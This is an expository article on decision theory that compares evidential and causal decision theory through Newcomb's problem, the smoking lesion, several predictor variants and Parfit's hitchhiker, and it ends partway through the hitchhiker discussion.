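# Decision problems with predictors, and what counterfactuals mean in them

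## Decision problems, predictors and three ways of supposing

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. In most textbook problems, the uncertain part of the world does not depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. For example, whether it rains does not depend on whether anyone expects the agent to carry an umbrella. In a smaller and much disputed group of problems, someone or something, called a predictor, forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind.

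People who disagree about these problems mostly agree on the facts of each case, but they disagree about how to answer the question "what if I did otherwise?" Answering it requires changing something in one's picture of the world and keeping the rest as it was. If a predictor has already acted, for example, one has to decide whether the forecast changes along with the choice or stays the same.

### Acts, states and expected utility

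A decision problem contains acts, the options open to the agent, and states, the ways the rest of the world might be. An act and a state together make an outcome. The agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The agent's credence in a claim is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes it, and the agent's credences obey the laws of probability.

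The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces these ideas with the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing is worth 10 to him and the effort of studying is worth −2.

| | He passes | He fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 |

Studying makes passing more likely, so it would be a bad argument for the student to reason that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. Not studying does dominate studying, meaning that it does better in every state, as each column of the table shows.

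Expected utility takes account of this. It is the average of an act's possible utilities, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding state if the agent performs the act. Say the student's chance of passing is 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has one of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. All schools of decision theory agree that he should study, but they disagree about what "if" means in "the probability of passing if he studies".

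### Two rules

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. The probability of a state *s* given an act *a*, written P(s | a), is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. In the notation of Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, with V for utility, the rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

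EDT(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. In effect the agent imagines learning that it has done *a*, revises its other beliefs to fit, and asks how good the world now looks. The act counts as a piece of news.

One event can be evidence for another without causing it. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will be heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause.

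Its defenders have formulated this in several ways, which Gallow compares in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted each outcome by the agent's credence in a counterfactual, "if I were to do *a*, outcome *o* would result". This formula works as long as there is always a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow illustrates how it can go wrong with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would have landed, "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both get credence zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and the formula wrongly permits taking it.

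David Lewis's version does not need that assumption. Lewis divided the possibilities into causal hypotheses (his own term was "dependency hypotheses"), each of which gives a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. Such a hypothesis may specify only the chances of various results. With K for a causal hypothesis, the rule is to maximise

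CDT(a) = Σ P(K) × V(a and K)

The weights here are the agent's unconditional credences, held before it supposes anything about its act. Replacing P(K) with P(K | a) turns the formula back into EDT. So the two theories can agree about what each hypothesis implies and differ only over whether the agent's act should count as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

The Gibbard–Harper and Lewis formulas give the same numbers if each act has a determinate outcome and an outcome settles everything the agent cares about. In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis held that causal theorists share one idea and differ mainly in emphasis and formulation.

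### Structural equations

There is another way to write CDT, and it comes from statistics and computer science. A structural equation model describes a system by a set of variables and, for each variable that has causes in the model, an equation that computes its value from those causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
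- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. In these equations, unlike those in algebra, the right-hand side causes the left, and not the reverse.

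An intervention sets a variable from outside, and the model represents it by replacing that variable's equation with a constant. To find out what would happen if someone forced the flame to low, we replace the second equation with Flame = 1 and solve again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because the intervention changes nothing upstream of the flame. A cook who merely notices that the flame is low is conditioning rather than intervening. The cook keeps all three equations and works backwards, concluding that someone must have turned the knob down.

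Causal decision theorists who use these models treat the agent's act as an intervention. Their formula replaces P(s | a) in the evidential formula with P(s | do(a)). The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks that the act is "*made* to happen", in the words of Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022). Vassend traces this version of CDT to Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), which held that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists was misplaced and came down to whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about.

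### A banana and a migraine

The two rules can disagree even in a model with three variables. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days, but she cannot feel it. The deficiency causes her to be more likely to eat a banana in the morning and more likely to get a migraine. On days when she is deficient, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and, independently, a 90% chance of a migraine. On other days each chance is 10%. The banana has no effect on the migraine. Eating a banana has a utility of 1 for her, and a migraine has a utility of −20. Should she eat the banana?

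Out of every thousand mornings, she is deficient on 200, and she eats a banana on 180 of those. She also eats one on 80 of the other 800. She is therefore deficient on 180 of the 260 mornings when she eats a banana, and about 170 of the 260 (65%) end in a migraine. She is deficient on only 20 of the 740 mornings without a banana, and about 90 of the 740 (12%) end in a migraine. These percentages are the conditional probabilities, and they make eating a banana strong evidence that she will get a migraine.

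To intervene, we delete the equation that makes eating the banana depend on potassium, and set the value directly to "eats" or "doesn't eat". With either setting, Cheryl is still deficient on 200 mornings in a thousand, and the migraine rate is 260 in a thousand.

| | Migraine, conditional on the act | Value by EDT | Migraine, under intervention | Value by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 65% | −12.1 | 26% | −4.2 |
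| Don't eat | 12% | −2.4 | 26% | −5.2 |

EDT in its simplest form has her skip the banana. CDT has her eat it, for a gain of exactly one banana.

Lewis's formula gives the same result. Cheryl has two causal hypotheses, and on both, what she eats makes no difference to her chance of a migraine. She has credence 0.2 that the chance is 90% and credence 0.8 that it is 10%. Eating is worth 1 − 18 = −17 on the first hypothesis and 1 − 2 = −1 on the second, so the formula gives 0.2 × (−17) + 0.8 × (−1) = −4.2.

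Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same contrast in terms of populations, using smoking instead of bananas. Conditioning compares the people who in fact smoke with those who don't, while intervening compares a scenario in which everybody smokes with one in which nobody does. Sjölander also points out that the probabilities in both rules belong to the agent's own model of its situation, a point that authors in this field often leave vague. That model may be wrong, so how well an agent does by following a rule is a separate question.

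The disagreement over the banana is also less robust than the table suggests, because it depends on Cheryl's not knowing her potassium level. If she knew she was deficient, her chance of a migraine would be 90% with or without a banana, and both rules would let her eat it. Defenders of EDT have argued that a reflective agent usually knows enough about the causes of its own choice to remove the disagreement in this way. The disagreement also disappears if Cheryl believes, as she deliberates, that her choice is free of its usual causes. Her credences then no longer contain the correlation, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. How far either reply extends to problems with predictors is disputed.

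### How the subject began

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a conflict between dominance and maximising expected utility. Martin Gardner brought it to a wide readership in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. The following year, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve it: 89 would take only the closed box, 37 would take both, and 22 proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker had suggested, in a letter to Lewis, calculating with the probabilities of counterfactuals. Gibbard and Harper developed this suggestion in a 1978 paper that distinguished causal from evidential decision theory, and Lewis published his own version in 1981. Later,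 people who wanted to design artificial agents also took up the subject. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that tests alone cannot give high confidence in a very capable system, because it may meet situations its programmers never imagined, and that its designers therefore need an exact account of what a good decision is.

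### The act, the policy and the program

For a designer, "what if the agent did otherwise?" has more than one meaning. Suppose a bank runs a program on every loan application. Last night an auditor ran a copy of that program on one applicant's file and wrote down the answer, "refuse". This morning the branch runs the program on the same file, and it refuses the loan. What if it had granted the loan?

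One can suppose a different act. The machine in the branch then prints "grant", but everything that does not depend causally on this morning's printout stays the same, so the auditor's note still reads "refuse".

One may instead suppose a different policy. A policy maps every input an agent could receive to what it would do on that input. With two possible inputs and two possible acts there are four policies, and with ten inputs and two acts there are 1,024. Here, supposing a different policy means supposing that the bank had installed another rule from the start. The auditor's note might then have been different, and so might the treatment of files that no customer will ever submit.

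One can also suppose that the program has a different output, so that the same code, given the same file, returns "grant" wherever anyone runs it, both in the branch and on the auditor's laptop. A program here is a fixed procedure that computes an output from an input. In their standard forms, EDT and CDT rank acts. Updateless decision theory (UDT) ranks policies, and functional decision theory (FDT) ranks outputs of the agent's decision procedure.

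The last supposition, a program-level counterfactual, keeps the code and the input and changes the output. A procedure that doubles numbers returns 6 when given 3, so asking what would follow if that same procedure returned 7 is asking what would follow if twice three were seven. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible antecedents counterpossibles, and they disagree about what makes one true and another false. Program-level counterfactuals are easy to confuse with input-level counterfactuals, which are claims about what an agent would output if given a certain input. The auditor can test an input-level claim by inventing an applicant, typing in the details and seeing what the program returns. Such a claim can be plainly true even if the situation that the input describes could never exist.

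Neither standard tool, conditioning or intervening, helps much. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action. An agent that could describe itself and its world accurately enough would give every other action probability zero, and computing P(s | a) for those actions would require dividing by zero. Leaving the agent a little uncertain about itself avoids the division but can produce odd results. If an agent would take the better action only after a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, then taking that action would be evidence of damaged hardware, and the agent might rate the worse action higher. Intervening, by contrast, changes one variable and leaves alone whatever that variable does not cause, so it yields a world in which the branch's copy of the program grants the loan and the auditor's copy refuses it, even though both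 run the same code on the same file.

Kocurek thinks the difficulty is real but arises in fewer cases than it seems to. The phrase "the agent's program" need not refer to the same function in every possibility. "If the bank's program had granted the loan" can mean "if the bank had used a program that grants it", which is possible, though close to supposing a different policy. People rarely know what procedure they use to decide, so this reading will usually be enough for them. An artificial agent that can read its own source code and is certain which function it computes may have to suppose something impossible. Kocurek argues that the problem can be solved even then, and lists several existing accounts of counterpossibles that might work, but leaves the choice among them open.

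## Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast this choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and cannot now change what the boxes hold.

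| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally and will never face the problem again. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out two further conditions about the predictor's accuracy. The predictor is right equally often about people who take one box and people who take two, and nothing the agent knows about itself suggests that it is easier or harder to predict than anyone else. Without the second condition, the agent could not apply the predictor's track record to its own case.

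### The two calculations

Let p be the probability that the forecast is correct. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so the two acts have these values:

- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth $101,000. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure $1,000. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would be 0.55.

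If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT favours one-boxing when the average of the two accuracies exceeds 0.5005. Neal considers a predictor that correctly predicts 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, for an average of 55%. EDT still favours one-boxing, even though a one-boxer has an 80% chance of finding the box empty, because the chance of the million is 20% if the agent one-boxes and only 10% if the agent two-boxes.

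CDT recommends taking both boxes regardless of the predictor's accuracy. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. The agent's choice cannot affect the contents, so q is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

Nozick thought that people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal doubts this, and a little evidence supports him. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had forecast their choice from their answers to earlier questions. They also told them that 92% of people who took only the closed box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the participants, 65% took only the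 closed box. However, the program did not exist and the stakes were around a dollar, so they had little reason to think hard.

### The case for taking both boxes

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are persuaded by the indicative "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by the counterfactual "if I took only one box, I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both". Both sentences can be true of the same person. For Lewis, only the counterfactual bears on what to do, because it describes the difference that the choice makes, and the choice can't affect whether the million is already there.

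Nozick illustrated the point by imagining a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows the friend would advise taking both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. It would be strange to ignore advice that a better-informed well-wisher would give in every case. James Joyce, who wrote a book-length defence of CDT, accordingly held that a one-boxer who leaves with a million has still made "an irrational choice that cost her $1,000".

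Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, challenge the argument's assumption that the choice and the contents are independent. They argue that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are coherent over time, so the predictor examined the same character that now produces the decision. They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through happens after the ball has left the club, yet a golfer who means to stop at impact will hit the ball badly.

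A causal decision theorist can accept that one's character is a common cause of the forecast and the choice. Before hitting the ball, the golfer forms the plan to stop the swing, and the plan spoils the stroke. Someone in Newcomb's problem, however, can start thinking after the predictor has finished. Neal objects that people do reconsider their views and change them, and that an account on which the decision was really made beforehand does not allow for this.

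### The smoking lesion

The banana and migraine cases in the previous section have the same structure as a better-known case, the smoking lesion. Susan lives in a world where smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the case numbers that match Newcomb's problem. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to Susan, and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

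Nearly everyone thinks that she should smoke, and CDT implies the same. The simplest form of EDT implies that she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. This is embarrassing for evidential decision theorists, since the reasoning looks the same as their reasoning for taking one box.

Philosophers usually reply with the tickle defence, the idea that a reflective agent knows more about the causes of her choice than the example allows for, as with Cheryl's banana. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to smoke, and Susan can tell whether she wants to. Once she has noticed her craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion (in statistical terms, the craving screens off the act from the lesion), so EDT permits her to smoke.

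Neal suspects that this explanation was found after the fact. Most people judge at once that Susan should smoke, and he doubts that they get there by reasoning about what her craving has already revealed. He also describes a variant in which everyone wants to smoke equally strongly and knows the statistics, but the lesion affects which decision rule a person finds convincing, so Susan has no tickle to notice before she decides. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, had dismissed such a lesion as absurd, arguing that it would have to promote smoking among people who didn't know that smoking was a symptom. Neal answers that one can imagine a world in which everyone does know. He thinks Susan should still smoke there, though he grants that this is an intuition an evidential decision theorist may not share.

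The tickle defence also has a drawback. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from the agent's inclinations, and the agent can feel those inclinations, then the choice is no longer evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT favours taking both boxes. It is possible to calculate how much the agent must fail to know about itself for one-boxing to remain the better choice. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, imagines a predictor that has all of the agent's data and more. The predictor calculates a probability that the agent will one-box, and fills the opaque box with that probability.

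Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to choose one box or both. If it believes that the predictor's extra data has moved the probability of one-boxing to either 0.6 or 0.4, then choosing one box raises the expected chance of a full box to 0.52, and choosing both lowers it to 0.48. The difference of 0.04 is worth $40,000, so EDT favours one box. If the extra data could have moved the probability only to 0.51 or 0.49, the difference shrinks to 0.0004. That is worth $400, less than the visible $1,000, so EDT favours both boxes. If the predictor knows nothing that the agent doesn't, the two theories always agree.

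Yudkowsky and Soares offer another way to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, by asking which contracts a follower of CDT would sign in advance. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she would sign a contract forcing her to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to expect that choice. She would refuse a contract forcing her not to smoke, because signing it would not prevent cancer. So even by CDT's standards, a predictor differs from a lesion, at least until the prediction is made. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference should still matter afterwards, and under their theory, FDT, the agent both one-boxes and smokes.

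### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers receive $990,000 on average and two-boxers receive $11,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up with so much less money if two-boxing is rational.

Lewis replied that he had never had the chance to be rich. By the time two-boxers choose, there is no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor *pre*-rewards irrationality, since it places the money before anyone acts irrationally.

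Lewis did not think that this settled the matter. He called the result a standoff, because the two sides cannot even agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whichever theory of rationality is true. To show this to someone who accepts EDT, a predictor would have to announce that it will leave a million only for people who make the choice that EDT condemns. But if EDT condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign of the million, so EDT recommends it. The same reasoning applies to two-boxing, so no such predictor is possible. Someone who accepts EDT can therefore never foresee that the rational choice will leave her poorer on average, and has no reason to accept Lewis's moral.

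Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, develops the two-boxers' reply with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as before, but the observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. Blue grows far richer, even though he gives up $1,000 each time and Green gives up nothing. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Like Blue, one-boxers then do well because someone gives opportunities to people with a feature they have.

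Wells does not conclude that wealth tells us nothing about rationality. It is good evidence when everyone has the same opportunities, and he constructs a problem of that kind in which EDT does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which, and has set a light:

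- On, if the box holds the cheque and it expected the agent to take the box for free.
- Off, if the box holds the bill and it expected the agent to pay.
- On or off by a coin toss in the other two cases.

The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to.

If the predictor is perfect and the light is on, an agent who pays for the box cannot face the bill, because the bill and a forecast of "pay" would together have turned the light off. Paying therefore indicates a certain gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and has an expected value of about $2,667, so EDT recommends paying. When the light is off, paying has an expected value of about −$3,667 and taking the box for free indicates a certain loss of $4,000, so EDT again recommends paying. An agent who foresees that she will pay for the box either way expects to lose $2,000 on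 average if she looks at the light. EDT therefore recommends that she pay the $2,000 fee instead and take the box for free, which loses only $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT has no reason to pay the fee, because she can look at the light, take the box for free whatever it shows and gain $1,000 on average.

This is a real problem for EDT, and an unequal distribution of cheques does not explain it. But the loss arises because the agent chooses again after seeing the light. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself at the start to take the box for free would look at the light and earn as much as anyone. The case therefore counts against applying EDT one act at a time, but much less against the view that one should do what predictably makes one rich. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, separates these two ideas and holds that one-boxers' wealth does not vindicate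 EDT, because EDT's success does not carry over to other problems.

A causal decision theorist can also dispute what counts as success. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue, in which the two-boxer comes to hold that the mark of rationality is creating, rather than having, wealth over the long run. By this measure, a two-boxer adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left, while a one-boxer adds nothing.

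### When is a problem a fair test?

One can easily invent a problem that makes a bad decision rule look good. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor pays a fortune to people who follow that rule and fines everyone else, its followers will do very well, but we shouldn't conclude that the rule is good. Does Newcomb's problem favour one-boxers in the same way?

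Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor pays whenever it forecasts one-boxing, whether the agent one-boxes on principle, by mistake or because "one-box" comes first alphabetically. LessWrong's *fair problem class* defines a problem as fair if its payoffs depend only on the agent's choices and policies, and not directly on the algorithm that produced them. Under this definition, it is fair to give $10 to anyone who chooses X, but unfair to give it to people who choose X because it comes earlier in the alphabet and not to people who choose X for the money.

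Under this definition, Bluecomb does not test anything, since eye colour is neither a choice nor a policy. Whether Newcomb's problem meets it depends on how the predictor works. In the brain-scan version, the payoff goes to people with a certain neural property. A person who lacks it and takes one box gets nothing, so the payoff depends on the property and only usually matches the choice. In the ideal version, the prediction would have been different if the agent had been disposed, for whatever reason, to choose differently. Two-boxers tend to picture the first kind of predictor and one-boxers the second. The usual statement of the problem fits both, because it gives only the predictor's accuracy.

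### Scoring a theory by imposing it on a population

Sjölander offers a test that picks out this difference. He complains that authors declare one theory better than another without saying what would make it better. He takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who can spread a decision theory through a population, for example by education, and scores each theory by the average utility people would have if everyone followed it.

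In the smoking lesion, CDT can't do worse than EDT on this measure as long as people have correct beliefs and a theory affects their lives only through the acts it leads to. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because a person's decision theory may also influence the forecast, and through it the contents of the box.

Suppose the predictor is accurate enough that people taught EDT take one box, while people taught CDT take both. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. Teaching CDT gains each person $1,000 but costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average. CDT therefore scores higher only if Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small sum to the large one.

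A predictor's accuracy does not determine Δ. A predictor that looks only at age, sex and schooling might be accurate in today's population because those traits correlate with how people choose. If the policy-maker then taught everyone a new theory, neither the traits nor the forecasts would change, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better by $1,000 per person. A predictor that measures eye movements or neural activity might detect the new theory. If teaching CDT raised the rate of two-box forecasts by even one percentage point, people would lose $10,000 on average to gain $1,000.

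The test makes the disagreement precise, but a two-boxer need not accept it as a measure of rationality. It evaluates a theory by all the consequences of teaching it to people, including predictions made before they choose. Lewis could have agreed that a government should raise its citizens to be one-boxers and still maintained that each of them, when choosing, would needlessly give up $1,000 by taking only one box.

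### A predictor that sorts people into categories

Neal, a statistician, thinks the debate over Newcomb's problem has lasted so long because people argue about it in the abstract. He describes a way to build a predictor that needs no new technology. The predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and the volume of their brains. It then predicts each person's choice from how often people in the same category take one box.

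In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor that forecast the majority choice in each category would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To even out the two rates, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for about 14% of people in the first, chosen at random. It is then right 77% of the time for each group, far above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

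The predictor has to deceive test subjects to get its statistics. People's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with a million dollars at stake, so the predictor must put subjects in front of real boxes and convince them, with fake evidence, that it already has a certain accuracy. If the resulting data don't allow that accuracy, it tries again with new subjects and a lower figure. Once the claimed accuracy matches what the predictor can achieve, later participants can correctly believe the figure.

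Participants must also not know too much. Viger and colleagues make fun of two-boxers with a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, she takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. Neal points out that this contestant knows what Cassandra asked and knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and then even EDT favours taking both. In much of his paper, Neal calculates how much a participant can know before this happens. Someone who knows neither her own category nor anything else that sets her apart should trust the predictor's overall accuracy. Someone who knows her category but has no idea how its members choose can end up with a somewhat different figure. In one example with an overall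 accuracy of 70%, a person who knows she is in a category containing 20% of the population should think the forecast about 63% likely to be right, which is still easily high enough for EDT to favour one box.

Neal argues for taking both boxes using a simpler case, the "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It estimates whether most people in a town would take one box. If so, it puts $1 million in every opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants know that 80% of the town would make the same choice, but not which choice. If they start out thinking both possibilities equally likely and see themselves as typical, then choosing one box should make them 80% confident that the opaque box is full. EDT therefore assigns an expected value of $800,000 to taking one box and $201,000 to taking both. Yet within any one town, everyone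 who takes both boxes leaves exactly $1,000 richer than everyone who takes one, so the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

Neal then returns to individual forecasts. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and bowling scores. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but nobody knows which of these differences it uses or how they influence the choice. If a participant learned the whole causal story, he argues, she would see that she should take both boxes. Because this holds for every possible story, she should take both even without knowing which one is true. He suggests that this is harder to see than in the smoking lesion problem only because there are many possible stories instead of two.

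Ahmed had already rejected this form of argument. The agent's choice is evidence about the box before she learns the causal story, but not afterwards. An evidential decision theorist sees these as two different problems and can answer them differently without contradiction. Anyone who insists that the answers must match is assuming that evidence without causal influence is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

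Sjölander's test also gives a different result for the impersonal case. Within one town, two-boxers do better than their one-boxing neighbours by $1,000. But a town where everyone learned EDT before the predictor took its sample does better than a town where everyone learned CDT, by $999,000 per person. Neal has shown that two-boxing is the better choice for an individual who takes the town as given, but not that a person who asks how people like herself should choose is making a mistake.

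### A predictor that simulates the chooser

Sorting people into categories will not make predictions, say, 99.99% accurate, because some people waver, and a stray memory or a broken pencil may decide their choice. Neal argues that a predictor could foresee such choices only by measuring a person's brain in enormous detail and simulating both her thoughts and the room she is in. He doubts that this is physically possible for every person, because quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying and a small inaccuracy might change the decision. An artificial agent on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to duplicate, but he sets that case aside as a different problem, because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

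Suppose that such a simulation is possible. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works in the same way as a conscious mind is also conscious. The simulation then has the same thoughts as the original, including "I am standing in front of two boxes". Someone deciding cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

This changes the causal calculation. If she is the real chooser, taking one box instead of both costs $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice is what causes the predictor to fill the box, so taking one box gains the real chooser $1,000,000. With a credence of one half in each, CDT puts one-boxing ahead by

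½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as her credence that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001, so the result does not depend on the even split.

CDT and EDT now agree, and no backward causation is involved. Neal concludes that the strong intuition for taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect is not evidence against CDT. The argument depends on the simulation wanting the real person to get the money. A simulation that cared only about herself would gain nothing either way, so she would choose as if she were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person.

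He adds a curious result about unreliable simulations. Let the predictor run three, each with its own random variation, and go by the majority. Suppose that the chooser and all three simulations use some random device to take both boxes with a small probability e. The opaque box is empty only if at least two simulations happen to take both, which has a probability of about 3e². The expected payoff is therefore about

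$1,000,000 × (1 − 3e²) + $1,000 × e.

For small e, the second term grows faster than the first shrinks, because the forecast doesn't change if one of the three simulations takes both boxes, while the real person earns an extra $1,000 if she does. The best value of e is about 1 in 6,000, and the gain over always taking one box is eight cents. Neal takes this to refute the idea that a person and her simulations must be treated as one agent making one choice. The calculation does show that their acts can differ, but all four still use the same value of e, so someone who thinks of herself as choosing a policy for all of them would find the same eight-cent gain.

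Neal's argument for the near-perfect case requires that the predictor has created somebody the chooser might be. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a simulation, but also a mental model or a page of notes, and a page of notes isn't somebody the chooser might be. Neal would answer that notes can't predict people who waver so accurately. He accepts, though, that if a detailed simulation had no consciousness, a person who knew she was conscious would know she was real. She should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes. On his account, the right choice can therefore depend on whether the predictor's computer is conscious, even if its forecasts are equally good either way, whereas for EDT only the quality of the forecasts matters.

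## Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes: predicting a response to a situation that may never arise

In Newcomb's problem the agent always reaches the boxes and always chooses, so anyone can check the forecast against what the agent did. In some related problems, the forecast determines whether the agent gets to choose at all. The best known is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert. A driver stops and offers to take him to town if he will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She has no way to make him pay, but she is very good at telling whether people mean what they promise. If she thinks he won't pay, she drives on.

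Yudkowsky and Soares value the man's life at $1,000,000 and assume that the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Once the man is in town, CDT tells him to keep his money, because paying cannot affect a ride that is already over. EDT agrees with CDT here, unlike in Newcomb's problem. The man already knows he is safely in town, so learning that he had paid would tell him only that he was $1,000 poorer. A man who follows either theory, and knows that he does, cannot honestly promise to pay, and he loses $990,000 on average. A man who would pay loses $10,990 on average, because he pays $1,000 99% of the time and dies the other 1%.

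### What would a non-payer do in town?

Now suppose the driver is never wrong. Chris Leong pointed out in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) that it is then hard to say what the driver is predicting.

If a man never pays, the driver leaves him in the desert because, we want to say, he would not pay in town. But a driver who predicts perfectly never takes such a man to town. The claims that he is in town, that he never pays and that the driver only takes people who will pay cannot all be true. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so these claims can be used to prove both that he pays and that he doesn't. There seems to be no fact about what he would do in town for the driver to predict, although everyone who hears the story understands why she drove on.

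One repair is to let the driver make mistakes. In Leong's example, someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If it is 1, the driver picks the man up whether or not he would pay, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. If the number was 120 and she drove on, we can still ask without contradiction what he would have done in town if it had been 1. The incentives barely change. The ride costs $50, so a payer loses $50 and a non-payer loses $999,900 on average.

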